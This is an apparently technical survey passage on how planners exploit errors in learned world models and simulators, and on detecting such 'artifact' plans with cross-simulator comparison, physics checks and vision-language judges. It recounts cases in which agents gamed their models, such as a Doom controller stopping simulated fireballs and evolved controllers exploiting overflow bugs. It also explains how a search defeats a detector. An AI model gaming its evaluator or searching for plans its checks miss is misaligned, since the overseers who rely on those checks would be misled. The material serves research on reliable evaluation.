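Whether a few steps account for most of the return error in learned models has to be tested empirically, and it can't be inferred from the size of the prediction errors. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) uses a gridworld where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six numbers describe things that matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractions, such as a colour and a wandering object. Two models had almost the same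 total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the model whose added errors all fell on distractions, and 37% of the time with the model that also got the important things wrong.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the planner ignores the distractions and the researchers, who designed the task, already knew which numbers mattered. When they tried to estimate which numbers mattered from a learned model instead, they got a negative result.

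Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, study how the return error is spread over time. They tested three released families of world models (DIAMOND, IRIS and Simulus) on 26 Atari games, along with a few models they trained themselves. They gave each model 36 real frames, had it predict 60 steps under recorded actions, and compared each step with the real continuation under the same actions.

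To compute a return from predicted images, Liu and Tang trained a separate network for each game that detects from two consecutive frames whether the player scored or the episode ended. Because the network has no memory, replacing a predicted pair of frames with the real pair changes its output only at that step. They replaced the pairs at event transitions, where the player really earned a reward or the episode really ended, and at the steps just before and after. As a control, they replaced the same number of pairs at random. They measured how much of the average return error each kind of replacement removed.

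In 44 combinations of model and game that passed their reliability checks, the medians were as follows.

| Transitions replaced | Return error removed | Share of them at events |
|---|---|---|
| At events | 70% | 100% |
| At random | 17% | 16% |
| Largest squared pixel error | 15% | 19% |
| Largest structural difference (SSIM) | 11% | 15% |
| Largest perceptual difference (LPIPS) | 15% | 16% |

Replacing event transitions worked better than replacing random ones in 39 of the 44 cases, with a median difference of 44 percentage points. Replacing the worst-looking transitions worked slightly worse than replacing random ones. The models render events about as accurately as other transitions (the median ratio of pixel errors is 0.85), and a missed contact between ball and paddle takes up very few pixels.

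Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, is a clear case. For DIAMOND, replacing an average of 2.8 of the 60 steps removed 69% of the return error, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen steps increased it by 4%. Replacing all 60 removed 86%, so the reading network must account for some of the remaining error. Replacing the event steps without their neighbours increased the error, probably because the game displays a point slightly after the transition that earns it.

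The pattern doesn't depend on the separate reading network. When Liu and Tang used the models' own reward predictions instead, event replacements still beat random ones in all 25 cases where those predictions were reliable on real frames. Most of the missing events also aren't just late. A simple deterministic model on Freeway reproduced 9% of the scoring events at the right step, and only 15% when shifts of up to eight steps were allowed. A diffusion model trained on the same data reproduced 94%, and its return error was about a quarter as large. Training the same diffusion network without random sampling worked about as well, so the improvement came from the network, not the sampling.

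Better event predictions also help to choose between plans. Liu and Tang took 150 game states and ranked eight plans from each by predicted return. Replacing the event transitions improved the ranking in all seven cases with reliable measurements. The median regret (how much worse the top-ranked plan was than the best one, on a normalized scale) fell from 0.565 to 0.141. Random replacements hardly changed the ranking.

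Using this method to detect artifacts requires a paired real rollout, so the agent must carry out the plan or run it in an emulator before it can locate the real events. Replacing a prediction also leaves later predictions unchanged. If a model gets the ball's bounce wrong at step 20 and the paddle misses the ball at step 35, replacing step 35 repairs the return, although the mistake began at step 20. Hybrid runs would trace the error to the bounce. Liu and Tang conclude that event transitions cause most of the return error, but their test shows where the error enters the return, which may be later than where it started.

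The choice of plans matters more. Most of the tests used recorded actions, and even the eight plans for each state did not come from a long search for high reward. In 33 of the 44 cases, replacing real events removed far more error than replacing everything else. Liu and Tang take this to mean that the models mostly fail by missing real events. Missing a reward makes a plan look worse than it is, whereas a high-reward artifact requires the model to predict a reward that the environment doesn't provide.

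DIAMOND's predictions for Boxing look more like that. Its predicted return averaged 6.67, against a true return of 2.31. Replacing the steps where real events occurred removed only 12% of the error, while replacing all the other steps removed 72%, because the surplus points fell at different steps from the real ones. This result depends on how one reads the frames, since DIAMOND's own reward predictions for Boxing put most of the error at real events. Only five of the 44 cases were like this, but a planner that searches for high predicted returns would favour these errors.

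To check a plan in advance, an agent could look at the events the model predicts instead of the real ones. This requires no real rollout and would include the surplus points in Boxing, but Liu and Tang don't test this approach. It would also miss the imaginary key, which the agent picks up well before any reward, so the agent would need to start checking at a predicted event and work backwards.

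## Comparing the plan in a second simulator

Several of the tests for a faulty step need a simulator the agent can trust. Often the agent has only another imperfect one, such as a physics engine or a second learned model. Running the plan in that simulator can still help, because two simulators built in different ways may make errors in different places.

### Running the same plan twice

If the plan is a list of actions, both simulators get the same list. For example, HF-WM, the video world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), receives the first camera image and a policy's sequence of actions, and predicts everything that follows.

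If the agent reacts to what it sees, both simulators have to run the same policy instead of replaying the same actions. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests robot policies this way and points out that different world models can lead the same policy to different actions. Once the images differ, the policy acts differently in each simulator, and later differences no longer show which simulator mispredicted the effect of an action.

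The starting states must also match, including velocities and units, or the mismatch will look like a difference in the simulators' dynamics. Each simulator should run the plan several times, since some driving simulators give different results for the same test. The simulators diverge at the first step where their states differ by more than the states from repeated runs of one simulator do.

In the two-room environment, the two runs match until the agent reaches the solid wall. The world model then puts the agent on the far side, for a return of −5, while the second simulator leaves it on the near side, for a return of −20. If the returns were the same, the difference in states wouldn't matter for this plan.

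If two deterministic simulators run the same actions from the same starting state and disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. For example, a second simulator based on a floor plan that omits a real gap behind a cupboard would wrongly reject a plan that uses the gap.

Agreement between two simulators can be very weak evidence that a plan will work in reality. A second model trained on the same recordings may share the first one's errors, as the members of an ensemble can. Simulators with no data in common can still share a simplification. If both treat every floor as equally slippery, they will agree on a plan that fails on a wet floor.

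### What a second test adds to the odds

In the earlier calculation, 9 real plans and 8 artifacts passed the detector, so about 53% of the surviving plans were real. Suppose the agent runs these 17 plans in a second simulator that, like the detector, passes 90% of real plans and 20% of artifacts. If the simulator's errors are independent of the detector's, an average of 8.1 real plans and 1.6 artifacts pass, and the share of real plans rises to about 84%. If the simulator makes exactly the same errors as the detector, all 17 plans pass and the share stays at 53%.

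In odds, the calculation is

$$\frac{\text{real}}{\text{artifact}}=\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{0.9}{0.2}\times\frac{P(\text{second passes}\mid\text{real, first passed})}{P(\text{second passes}\mid\text{artifact, first passed})}$$

The last fraction is 4.5 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones.

Applying both tests to plans the agent has already executed can show where the pair lies between these extremes. Suppose 200 of those plans were artifacts and each test passes 40 of them. About 8 artifacts would pass both tests if the tests were independent, and all 40 would if they were identical. If 24 pass both, the second test passes 60% of the artifacts that passed the first, instead of 20%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two verdicts. If the correlation is also 0.5 among real plans, the second test raises the share of real plans only to about 64%.

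This count has to be made separately for artifacts and real plans. In a pooled sample, two accurate tests agree most of the time because both are usually right, even if their mistakes are independent. The sample also has to be fairly large, since 24 out of 40 is consistent with a true rate from about 45% to 75%. The plans should come from the planner the agent uses, because errors that are independent on ordinary plans may coincide on plans that a search has selected.

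A cruder simulator can be the better second test if its errors are independent of the world model's. One that passes 90% of real plans and catches only 60% of artifacts would raise the share of real plans among those that pass to about 72%, compared with 64% for the more accurate simulator with correlated errors.

### How often driving simulators agree

Engineers who test driving software in a simulator search for failures instead of successes, but they face much the same problem, because the failures they find may exist only in that simulator.

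In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured how often this happens with PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They built nearly the same plain scene in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, with a car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, an evolutionary search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to minimize the distance between them. Forty searches per simulator produced 400 scenarios, all of them collisions or near misses. They called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian, and then replayed every scenario in the other simulator.

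| Where the search found the scenario | Result there | Scenarios | Unsafe on replay in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Unsafe | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| PreScan | Safe | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Unsafe | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Safe | 164 | 0 (0%) |

The two simulators agreed well on scenarios found by searching in Pro-SiVIC and poorly on scenarios found by searching in PreScan. Of the PreScan scenarios, those that were unsafe in PreScan were only about 1.5 times as likely to be unsafe in Pro-SiVIC as those that were safe in PreScan. So the agreement between two simulators can depend heavily on which one the search used.

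Of the 151 unsafe PreScan scenarios that became safe in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC after missing them in PreScan. The simulators therefore differed in how things move and probably also in what the sensors pick up, even in a scene with no buildings or shadows. The only rule for PeVi's failures that Borg and colleagues found to hold in both simulators was that every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more was unsafe. They had no real car to test, so they could not tell which simulator was right about the rest.

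In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested whether two simulators together predict a third better than either does alone. Their "digital siblings" were BeamNG, which models a car as many masses joined by springs, and Udacity, which treats it as a rigid body. The third simulator was a digital twin, a software copy of a particular vehicle, here a 1:16-scale electric model car. They used a search to generate 10,260 roads for the siblings and grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the two siblings' failure rates, so the product is high only if the car often fails in both.

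Biagiola and colleagues did this for three lane-keeping networks, each trained once on plain simulated images and once on images processed to look real. In four of the six cases, the product correlated better with the failure rate in the digital twin than either sibling's rate did. In the case with the largest gain, the correlation was 0.46 for the product, 0.39 for BeamNG and 0.38 for Udacity, but two of the four gains were 0.01 or less. In one case the product did worse than both siblings. When they replaced failure rates in the siblings with how far the car strayed from the middle of its lane, BeamNG alone correlated better than the two siblings combined in all six cases.

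The second simulator thus mostly protected against relying on the worse of the two. This is still useful, because a tester without a digital twin doesn't know which simulator is worse.

In these experiments, each search used one simulator and the comparison came afterwards. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) instead ran every road in two simulators during the search and favoured roads on which both showed similar failures. They then reran a sample of the failures five times each in a third simulator. On average, 70% failed all five times, compared with 65% for the digital-siblings method. The figure for single-simulator searches was 47%, but part of that gap comes from a harder test, because those failures had to recur in both of the other simulators.

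The best pair of simulators depended on the driving system. For two of the three systems, BeamNG with Donkey (which served as the digital twin in the siblings experiment) had confirmation rates of 99% and 98%. For the third system, the same pair had only 25%, while BeamNG with Udacity had 80%. Measuring how independent two simulators are on one driving system could therefore give a badly wrong estimate for another.

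Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect, but they did not check this with a real car. Donkey and Udacity also share a game engine and both use rigid-body physics, so some of their agreement may come from shared simplifications. These don't make the two simulators agree on every failure, since for one system only 55% of the failures found with BeamNG and Udacity recurred in Donkey.

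### Video world models checked against real robots

Robotics researchers run policies inside a video world model, starting from real camera images, and compare each policy's success rate there with its success rate on the robot. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), the Pearson correlation *r* between the two rates is high when policies that do well on the robot also do well in the model.

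A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), uses the model's predictions only to rank the policies. Each policy's violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy the model ranks on the wrong side of it, or 0 if there is none. The MMRV is the average of these violations, so 0 means a perfect ranking. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, and the model predicts 50%, 40% and 90%. It swaps the first two, whose real rates differ by 30 points, and ranks the third correctly, so the MMRV is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.2.

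In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo to follow the movements of a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The predicted success rates ranked the versions accurately but were lower than the real ones.

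The team then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The model correctly predicted which changes would most harm their best policy's performance, with an *r* of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The experiments used more than 1,600 real trials in total. The generated videos still contained errors. In one, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else.

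Some later models have even higher correlations. HF-WM predicted the success rates of six policies with an *r* of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. Each policy had 90 matched real sessions. *ProWorld* (2026) reports an *r* of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. Correlations from so few points are imprecise. By a standard approximation, these results are compatible with true correlations as low as 0.85 for HF-WM and 0.83 for *ProWorld*.

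Performance also depends on how the model is built and trained. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven world models on eight tasks with over 324,000 rollouts and found that their reliability as evaluators varied with their training data, action representation and memory. *Physical Canvas* (2026) tested three policies on four tasks and found that adding state supervision to one model's training raised the average correlation within a task from 0.60 to 0.89. The gain was large on two tasks but minimal on a Rubik's Cube task, where the model was already close to its ceiling.

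Veo underestimated success, but some other world models overestimate it. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models made the tasks easier than they were in reality, though the comparison used only five real rollouts for each policy and task. *ProWorld* also overestimates success when the real rate is low. At a real rate of 10%, its fitted line predicts about 19%, down from 26% before the training data included failures.

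This kind of overestimate matters most for detecting artifacts because it comes from the model showing failures as successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a baseline model that generated videos of completed tasks from actions that had failed to grasp the object.

### Ranking policies and judging one plan

An agent with a single doubtful plan needs to know whether that plan will work, and a high correlation between success rates is weak evidence that a model can tell it. Suppose a model predicts success in a fraction *p* of the trials that really succeed and a fraction *q* of those that really fail. If a policy has a real success rate *x*, its predicted rate is

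$$y=q+(p-q)\,x$$

This is a straight line, so with enough trials the correlation is 1 and the ranking is perfect whenever *p* is greater than *q*. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.4, the model ranks all policies correctly. But it is only 1.5 times as likely to predict success for a plan that works as for one that fails. If there is one real plan for every four artifacts, a predicted success raises the chance that the plan is real from 20% to only 27%.

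The same formula gives a rough estimate for *ProWorld*. Its fitted line corresponds to a *q* of about 11% and a *p* of about 93%, so a predicted success would multiply the odds by almost 9. Without failures in the training data, the factor would be about 5. These estimates assume that *p* and *q* are the same for every policy and task.

An early test shows that assumption can fail badly. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a video world model partly on runs of a robot policy called OpenVLA, then compared its predictions with results from LIBERO, a conventional simulator that stood in for reality. They tested the original policy on four sets of tasks, as well as versions with random noise added to the actions.

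| Policy and tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Original, Object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Original, Goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Original, Long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underrated the familiar policy and overrated the noisy ones. As Quevedo and colleagues emphasize, it ranked the policies correctly within each group, but not between the groups. Over the four sets of tasks, the original policy averages 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the world model. The version with the least noise has a rate of 0.09 in LIBERO and 0.50 in the world model, so the world model ranks it above the original. The estimates have standard errors of up to 0.22, so the reversal could be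 due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 41-point overestimate for the slightly noisy policy.

For that noisy policy, *q* must be at least 0.45, because even a model that showed every real success as a success would have to show success in 45% of the failures to reach 0.50. For the original policy on the Long tasks, *q* is at most 0.30. The model therefore seems more likely to show a failure as a success when the actions are unlike those in its training data, and searching for high predicted reward often produces such actions.

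*DreamTrue* illustrates how a world model can be accurate on average and still get many individual outcomes wrong. It replayed 240 fixed action sequences from four policies on three tasks, each with an easy and a hard setting, and compared the outcomes with a physics simulator. Across the 24 combinations of task, setting and policy, the improved model's success rates were off by an average of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for the baseline. Its overall bias was only 0.42 points, or one success too many in 240. But if each combination had ten sequences, its success counts were off by 17 in total, so it got at least 17 individual outcomes wrong. The number could be higher, because a false success and a false failure in the same combination cancel out.

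Measuring how well a world model evaluates single plans would require comparing its evaluation of each plan with the real outcome, using plans that a planner had selected. The choice of test cases also matters when evaluating policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an error in the model.

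## Inspecting plans: reported cases, physical checks and automated judges

A person watching a predicted plan can sometimes spot an impossible step without running the plan. Researchers have found many artifacts this way, and they are now trying to automate the inspection with physical checks and vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video.

### The monsters that stopped shooting

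In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a level from the shooting game Doom. Monsters across the room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. Two networks learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. One compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and the other predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The controller then practised on these predictions.

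In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller found a way of moving that kept the world model's monsters from shooting in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such tricks were easier to find because the controller received the model's hidden state as an input, much as if a player could read the game engine's memory. The model's predictions can be decoded into images, so anyone who watched them could see the fireballs vanish.

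The model predicts several possible next states with their probabilities, and a temperature sets how randomly it picks among them. This temperature is different from the one that divides rewards in conditioned sampling. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each for 100 episodes of the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
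|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the model never generated a future in which monsters shoot, whatever the agent did. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model harder to exploit, and at 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the model.

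A viewer would need different knowledge to catch each fault. A fireball that goes out in mid-air breaks the rule that objects persist. A few seconds of monsters standing still could come from the real game, so the viewer has to know that real monsters don't hold their fire for a whole minute. The score is a better clue to this second fault, since the best published result on this level was 820.

### Exploits of hand-written simulators

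*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly select the best-scoring candidates and vary them, much as CEM does. Several of the anecdotes are about errors in hand-written simulators.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft on a carrier deck. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious and checked the search for bugs. After finding none, he examined the simulator and found that a large enough force overflowed the computer's number format and came out as zero. Because the score rewarded low stress on the plane and pilot, solutions that applied such a force received a perfect score.

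Karl Sims evolved simulated swimmers, and some reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each time step. For a part that swings like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is the swing rate in radians per second and h is the step length. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part with ω = 2 gains 4% more energy in 100 steps, while a part with ω = 20 reaches 50 times its original energy.

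In the third case, William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists recognized this as impossible and corrected their energy model. The next search broke another physical law, and they abandoned the collaboration.

People noticed these cases because of a suspiciously good score, strange motion or expert knowledge, so the cases can't show how many artifacts went unnoticed. Suppose 20 of 100 artifacts look odd, and researchers notice 90% of the odd ones but only 5% of the rest. They would notice 18 odd artifacts and 4 ordinary-looking ones, so odd artifacts would make up 82% of the reported cases but only 20% of all artifacts. Lehman and colleagues also chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, which favours striking cases. Such reports also leave out sound plans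 that someone mistook for a bug and discarded.

### Checking a predicted trajectory against physics

Some physical rules should hold whatever the training data. Objects don't vanish or duplicate, solid things don't pass through each other, and a cup doesn't move before something touches it. A robot can't move faster than its motors allow, and energy doesn't appear without a source.

Suppose a ball rolls off a shelf 1.25 metres high, and a robot earns a reward if it pushes a cup under the ball before it lands. The push takes 0.7 seconds. The model predicts that the ball will fall as shown in the middle column and that the cup will catch it.

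| Time since the ball left the shelf | Predicted fall | Fall under real gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.2 s | 8 cm | 20 cm |
| 0.3 s | 18 cm | 44 cm |
| 0.4 s | 32 cm | 78 cm |
| 0.5 s | 50 cm | 123 cm |

The distance fallen is ½*at*², so the predicted acceleration is 2 × 0.50/0.5² = 4 m/s², compared with 9.8 in reality. After falling 50 cm, the ball should also have gained 4.9 joules per kilogram of kinetic energy, but its predicted speed of 2 m/s accounts for only 2. In the model the ball lands after 0.79 seconds, which leaves time for the catch, but a real ball lands after 0.51 seconds, so the plan is an artifact.

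Errors of this kind are common. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, found that video generators make objects fall too slowly. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) computes three scores from a generated path to test whether energy, acceleration and horizontal momentum stay constant where they should. The ball above would pass a test for constant acceleration, because it accelerates at a steady 4 m/s². Only a comparison with real gravity would reveal the error.

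That comparison requires the scale of the scene and the frame rate, which a generated video may not provide. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also drop two balls at the same moment from different heights. Both should fall equally far in equal time, so an unknown scale or frame rate matters much less. In several generated videos, the higher ball fell more slowly.

Measurement noise is another difficulty. When acceleration is estimated from three neighbouring positions 0.1 seconds apart, an error of 1 cm in each position can shift the result by up to 4 m/s². When it is estimated from the total distance after half a second, a 1 cm error in that distance shifts the result by only 0.08 m/s².

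Like the round-trip check, a speed limit would catch a predicted jump into the middle of the second room but miss an agent that walks through a solid wall at normal speed. Only a solidity check could catch that walk, and only if it used the wall's actual location. If the model predicts a gap where there is none, walking through it breaks no physical law. A plan in which nothing moves also passes nearly every check. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) had to add a term for conservation of mass because a video generator could otherwise satisfy its physics-based reward with no motion.

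### Automating the checks on video

*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks for videos of robots. To check contact, the system tracks the object to find when it starts to move, then finds up to 12 frames in which the gripper is closest to it. A small vision-language model uses enlarged crops of those frames to estimate whether the two touch, because a gripper in front of an object can overlap it in the image without touching it. If the object moves without earlier contact, the system counts a violation. To check solidity, the system reconstructs the objects in three dimensions and sends frames in which one object seems to cross another's surface to Google's Gemini model for a verdict. Other checks cover vanishing or duplicated objects, bent robot arms and deformed objects.

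The system was tested on 761 generated videos, labelled by two people, and 130 real recordings. The average AUROC over the five checks was 0.894. The checks also flagged 8% to 18% of the real recordings, which should contain no violations.

False alarms matter most when violations are rare. People found objects passing through surfaces in 10.5% of videos from the generator Cosmos3 Nano, while the solidity check flagged 29.7%. Across all the generators, the check caught 92% of such violations. If it caught the same share in Cosmos3 Nano's videos, about two thirds of its flags on those videos were false.

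### How well people and vision-language models judge

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models on 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos. Each scene has four versions, two possible and two impossible. For example, a ball rolling straight on is possible if the path is clear and impossible if a brick blocks it, while a ball swerving is possible only if the brick is there. A judge therefore can't succeed by learning to flag swerving balls.

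A majority vote of three viewers was right 96% of the time overall and 92% on the hardest set. If the viewers made independent mistakes, a single viewer would be right about 89% of the time. The best vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Newer models do better on robot videos, though the results aren't directly comparable with that test. Yang, Ni and colleagues gave three current models 16 evenly spaced frames from each video. Gemini 4 Argon had an average AUROC of 0.828, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 0.769 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 0.746.

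In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared models' verdicts with 1,400 human ratings of whether a generated video satisfies a given criterion. Six of the seven criteria are physical, and the seventh is whether the robot follows its instruction. They trained one judge, WorldPhyReward, on their other ratings. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that match the human ratings.

| Judge | All seven criteria | Objects don't pass through each other | Contact causes motion |
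|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPhyReward | 73.7 | 78.8 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1 | 72.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.8 | 66.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.8 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.1 | 51.5 | 47.0 |

Unusable replies affect these figures, which may explain why one model falls below 50%. Qwen3.6-27B provides a more useful baseline because, on three criteria, including the one in the middle column, its accuracy and F1 score (another measure of agreement) exactly match those of a judge that calls every video plausible. Such a judge would get 64% on whether objects pass through each other, which is the judgment an agent would need about a plan that goes through a solid wall. GPT-6 Astra got only about two points more.

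Specially trained judges tend to do best on the data their developers collected. The trained judge from *RoboJudge* (2026) has a correlation of 0.719 with human ratings on that paper's own benchmark, but Chu and colleagues measured 0.427 on theirs. The contact, solidity and object-deformation checks from Yang, Ni and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on that team's own labels, but 0.76 to 0.79 on labels that Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected for *MiraBench*. Performance will probably drop by a similar amount on a new robot or task.

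Judges can also misreport what a video shows. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sometimes gave high success scores to videos in which the scene hardly changed.

### Surprise scores from video models

A video model can score a video without answering questions. It predicts the next part of the video, and its prediction error serves as its "surprise". Researchers borrowed the idea from studies of infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applies it to V-JEPA, which predicts latent states instead of pixels. The test uses pairs of videos that are identical except for one impossible event, and the model is right if the impossible video has the higher surprise.

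Bordes and colleagues report that V-JEPA was right on 98% of an older, simpler set of videos but on only 54% of *IntPhys 2*. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, reached 58%. V-JEPA 2's internal features may contain little information about whether an event is physically possible. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (2026), a simple classifier trained on those features distinguished possible events from impossible ones with about 58% accuracy, although it identified visual styles with 98% accuracy.

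Averaging error over a whole video makes the problem worse. Suppose a video has 100 short windows with an average error of 1, and an impossible event adds 0.5 to the error in three of them. The video's average rises by only 0.015. If the averages of matched videos typically differ by 0.05 for unrelated reasons, the impossible video has the higher average only about 62% of the time. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that V-JEPA's surprise followed almost the same curve in possible and impossible videos, which makes comparisons of averages very sensitive to noise. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) argues for measuring surprise at the place and time of the event.

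An agent with a doubtful plan has no matched video of a possible version, so it needs a surprise threshold that works across scenes. It must also measure surprise with a different model, because the plan already shows what its own world model predicted.

### Do artifacts look wrong?

An artifact may not look wrong to a person inspecting the plan, because a world model learns to produce images like those in its training data. Liu and Tang's finding that Atari models render event frames about as well as other frames is a reason to doubt that visual inspection will catch artifacts.

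Yang, Shen and colleagues tested the assumption on robot videos. They took successful robot actions and altered them so that they should fail, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. People then judged whether the predicted video looked physically plausible and whether it wrongly showed success. Videos from the generator Happy Horse looked plausible 97% of the time. The paper reports that they wrongly showed success 35.7% of the time in a table, but 62.1% in the text. Even at the lower rate, about a third of the videos must have looked plausible while wrongly showing success.

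That study inferred failure from the change to the actions. *World Models Dream of Success* instead ran the changed actions to confirm that they failed. For a real robot arm that had to pick up and place a cup, it compared the last predicted image with recorded images of a success and a failure. The prediction was closer to the success in 13 of 15 failing sequences in one set and in all 15 in the other. When the predicted image shows the cup in the right place, a viewer can't tell from it that the plan will fail.

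The same paper tested whether a model's own estimate of success could separate failing sequences from successful ones. On 484 failing and 1,196 successful sequences in simulation, a released model had an AUROC of 0.497. Further training that included confirmed failures raised the AUROC to 0.743, but the model then rejected 38% of successful sequences, compared with 31% after the same amount of training without those failures.

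The assumption therefore holds for only some artifacts. A cup that melts into the gripper looks wrong, but a cup that rises normally when the gripper never closed around it may look fine, because the outcome doesn't follow from the action and the video shows only the outcome.

### What to show a judge

A judge needs to see the plan's actions as well as the video. For example, a plan might close a gripper to 6 cm around a 5 cm cube, while the video shows the cube rising. The small gap is easy to miss in the video, but the commanded width makes it obvious that the gripper isn't holding the cube.

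The agent should also choose which frames to show the judge. It can use jumps in the predicted return to find the step where the reward appears, then show enlarged frames from just before and after it. Yang, Ni and colleagues gave the same Gemini model the same basic question with different sets of frames. The AUROC for solidity was 0.781 with 16 evenly spaced frames and 0.894 with frames selected using the geometry. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a judge that passes 90% of sound plans would catch about 43% of violations with evenly spaced frames and 69% with selected ones. If one plan in five is real and the rest are artifacts, a pass would raise the chance that a plan is real from 20% to 28% with evenly spaced frames, or to 42% with selected ones. These last two figures assume that every artifact visibly violates solidity, but many don't.

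The agent should also state the claimed cause, such as "the cube rises because the gripper holds it from step 14". The judge can then check a specific claim against the commands and frames instead of deciding whether the video looks right. For the gap behind the cupboard, the claim would be that the wall has an opening there. A judge who has never seen that stretch of wall should be able to answer "unknown", and the agent can then go and look. If the claimed cause happens well before the reward, as with the imaginary key, the judge also needs the frames from that earlier step. It is reasonable to guess that adding actions and causes helps the judge, but this still needs a test like the one for frames.

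It is better to hide the predicted return from the judge, because it could bias the verdict in favour of the plan. The program that reviews evidence in Yang, Ni and colleagues' system similarly receives frames and object outlines but no scores, and it can abstain when the evidence is too poor.

Before relying on a judge, the agent's designer can test it by mixing plans the agent has already executed into those the judge reviews, without revealing which ones worked. The executed plans can include some that succeeded in unfamiliar ways.

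## What happens when the planner searches against the detector

A detector that catches 80% of artifacts in a blind test can still let one through in almost every search, because the planner tries thousands of candidates. If the planner searches on predicted return alone and the detector checks the candidates afterwards, each extra candidate gives the detector another chance to miss an artifact. If the planner uses the detector's score while it searches, the search favours artifacts that the detector misses.

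### Misses that multiply with the number of candidates

In the earlier example, 4 of every 1,000 candidates were artifacts, 1 was a real plan, and the detector missed 20% of artifacts. The chance that a given candidate is an artifact that passes is therefore 0.004 × 0.2 = 0.0008. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one such artifact passes among *N* candidates is

$$1-(1-0.0008)^N$$

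The chance that at least one artifact gets past the detector is about 21% for 300 candidates and over 99% for 9,000. To reduce it to 5% for 9,000 candidates, the detector would have to catch 99.86% of artifacts.

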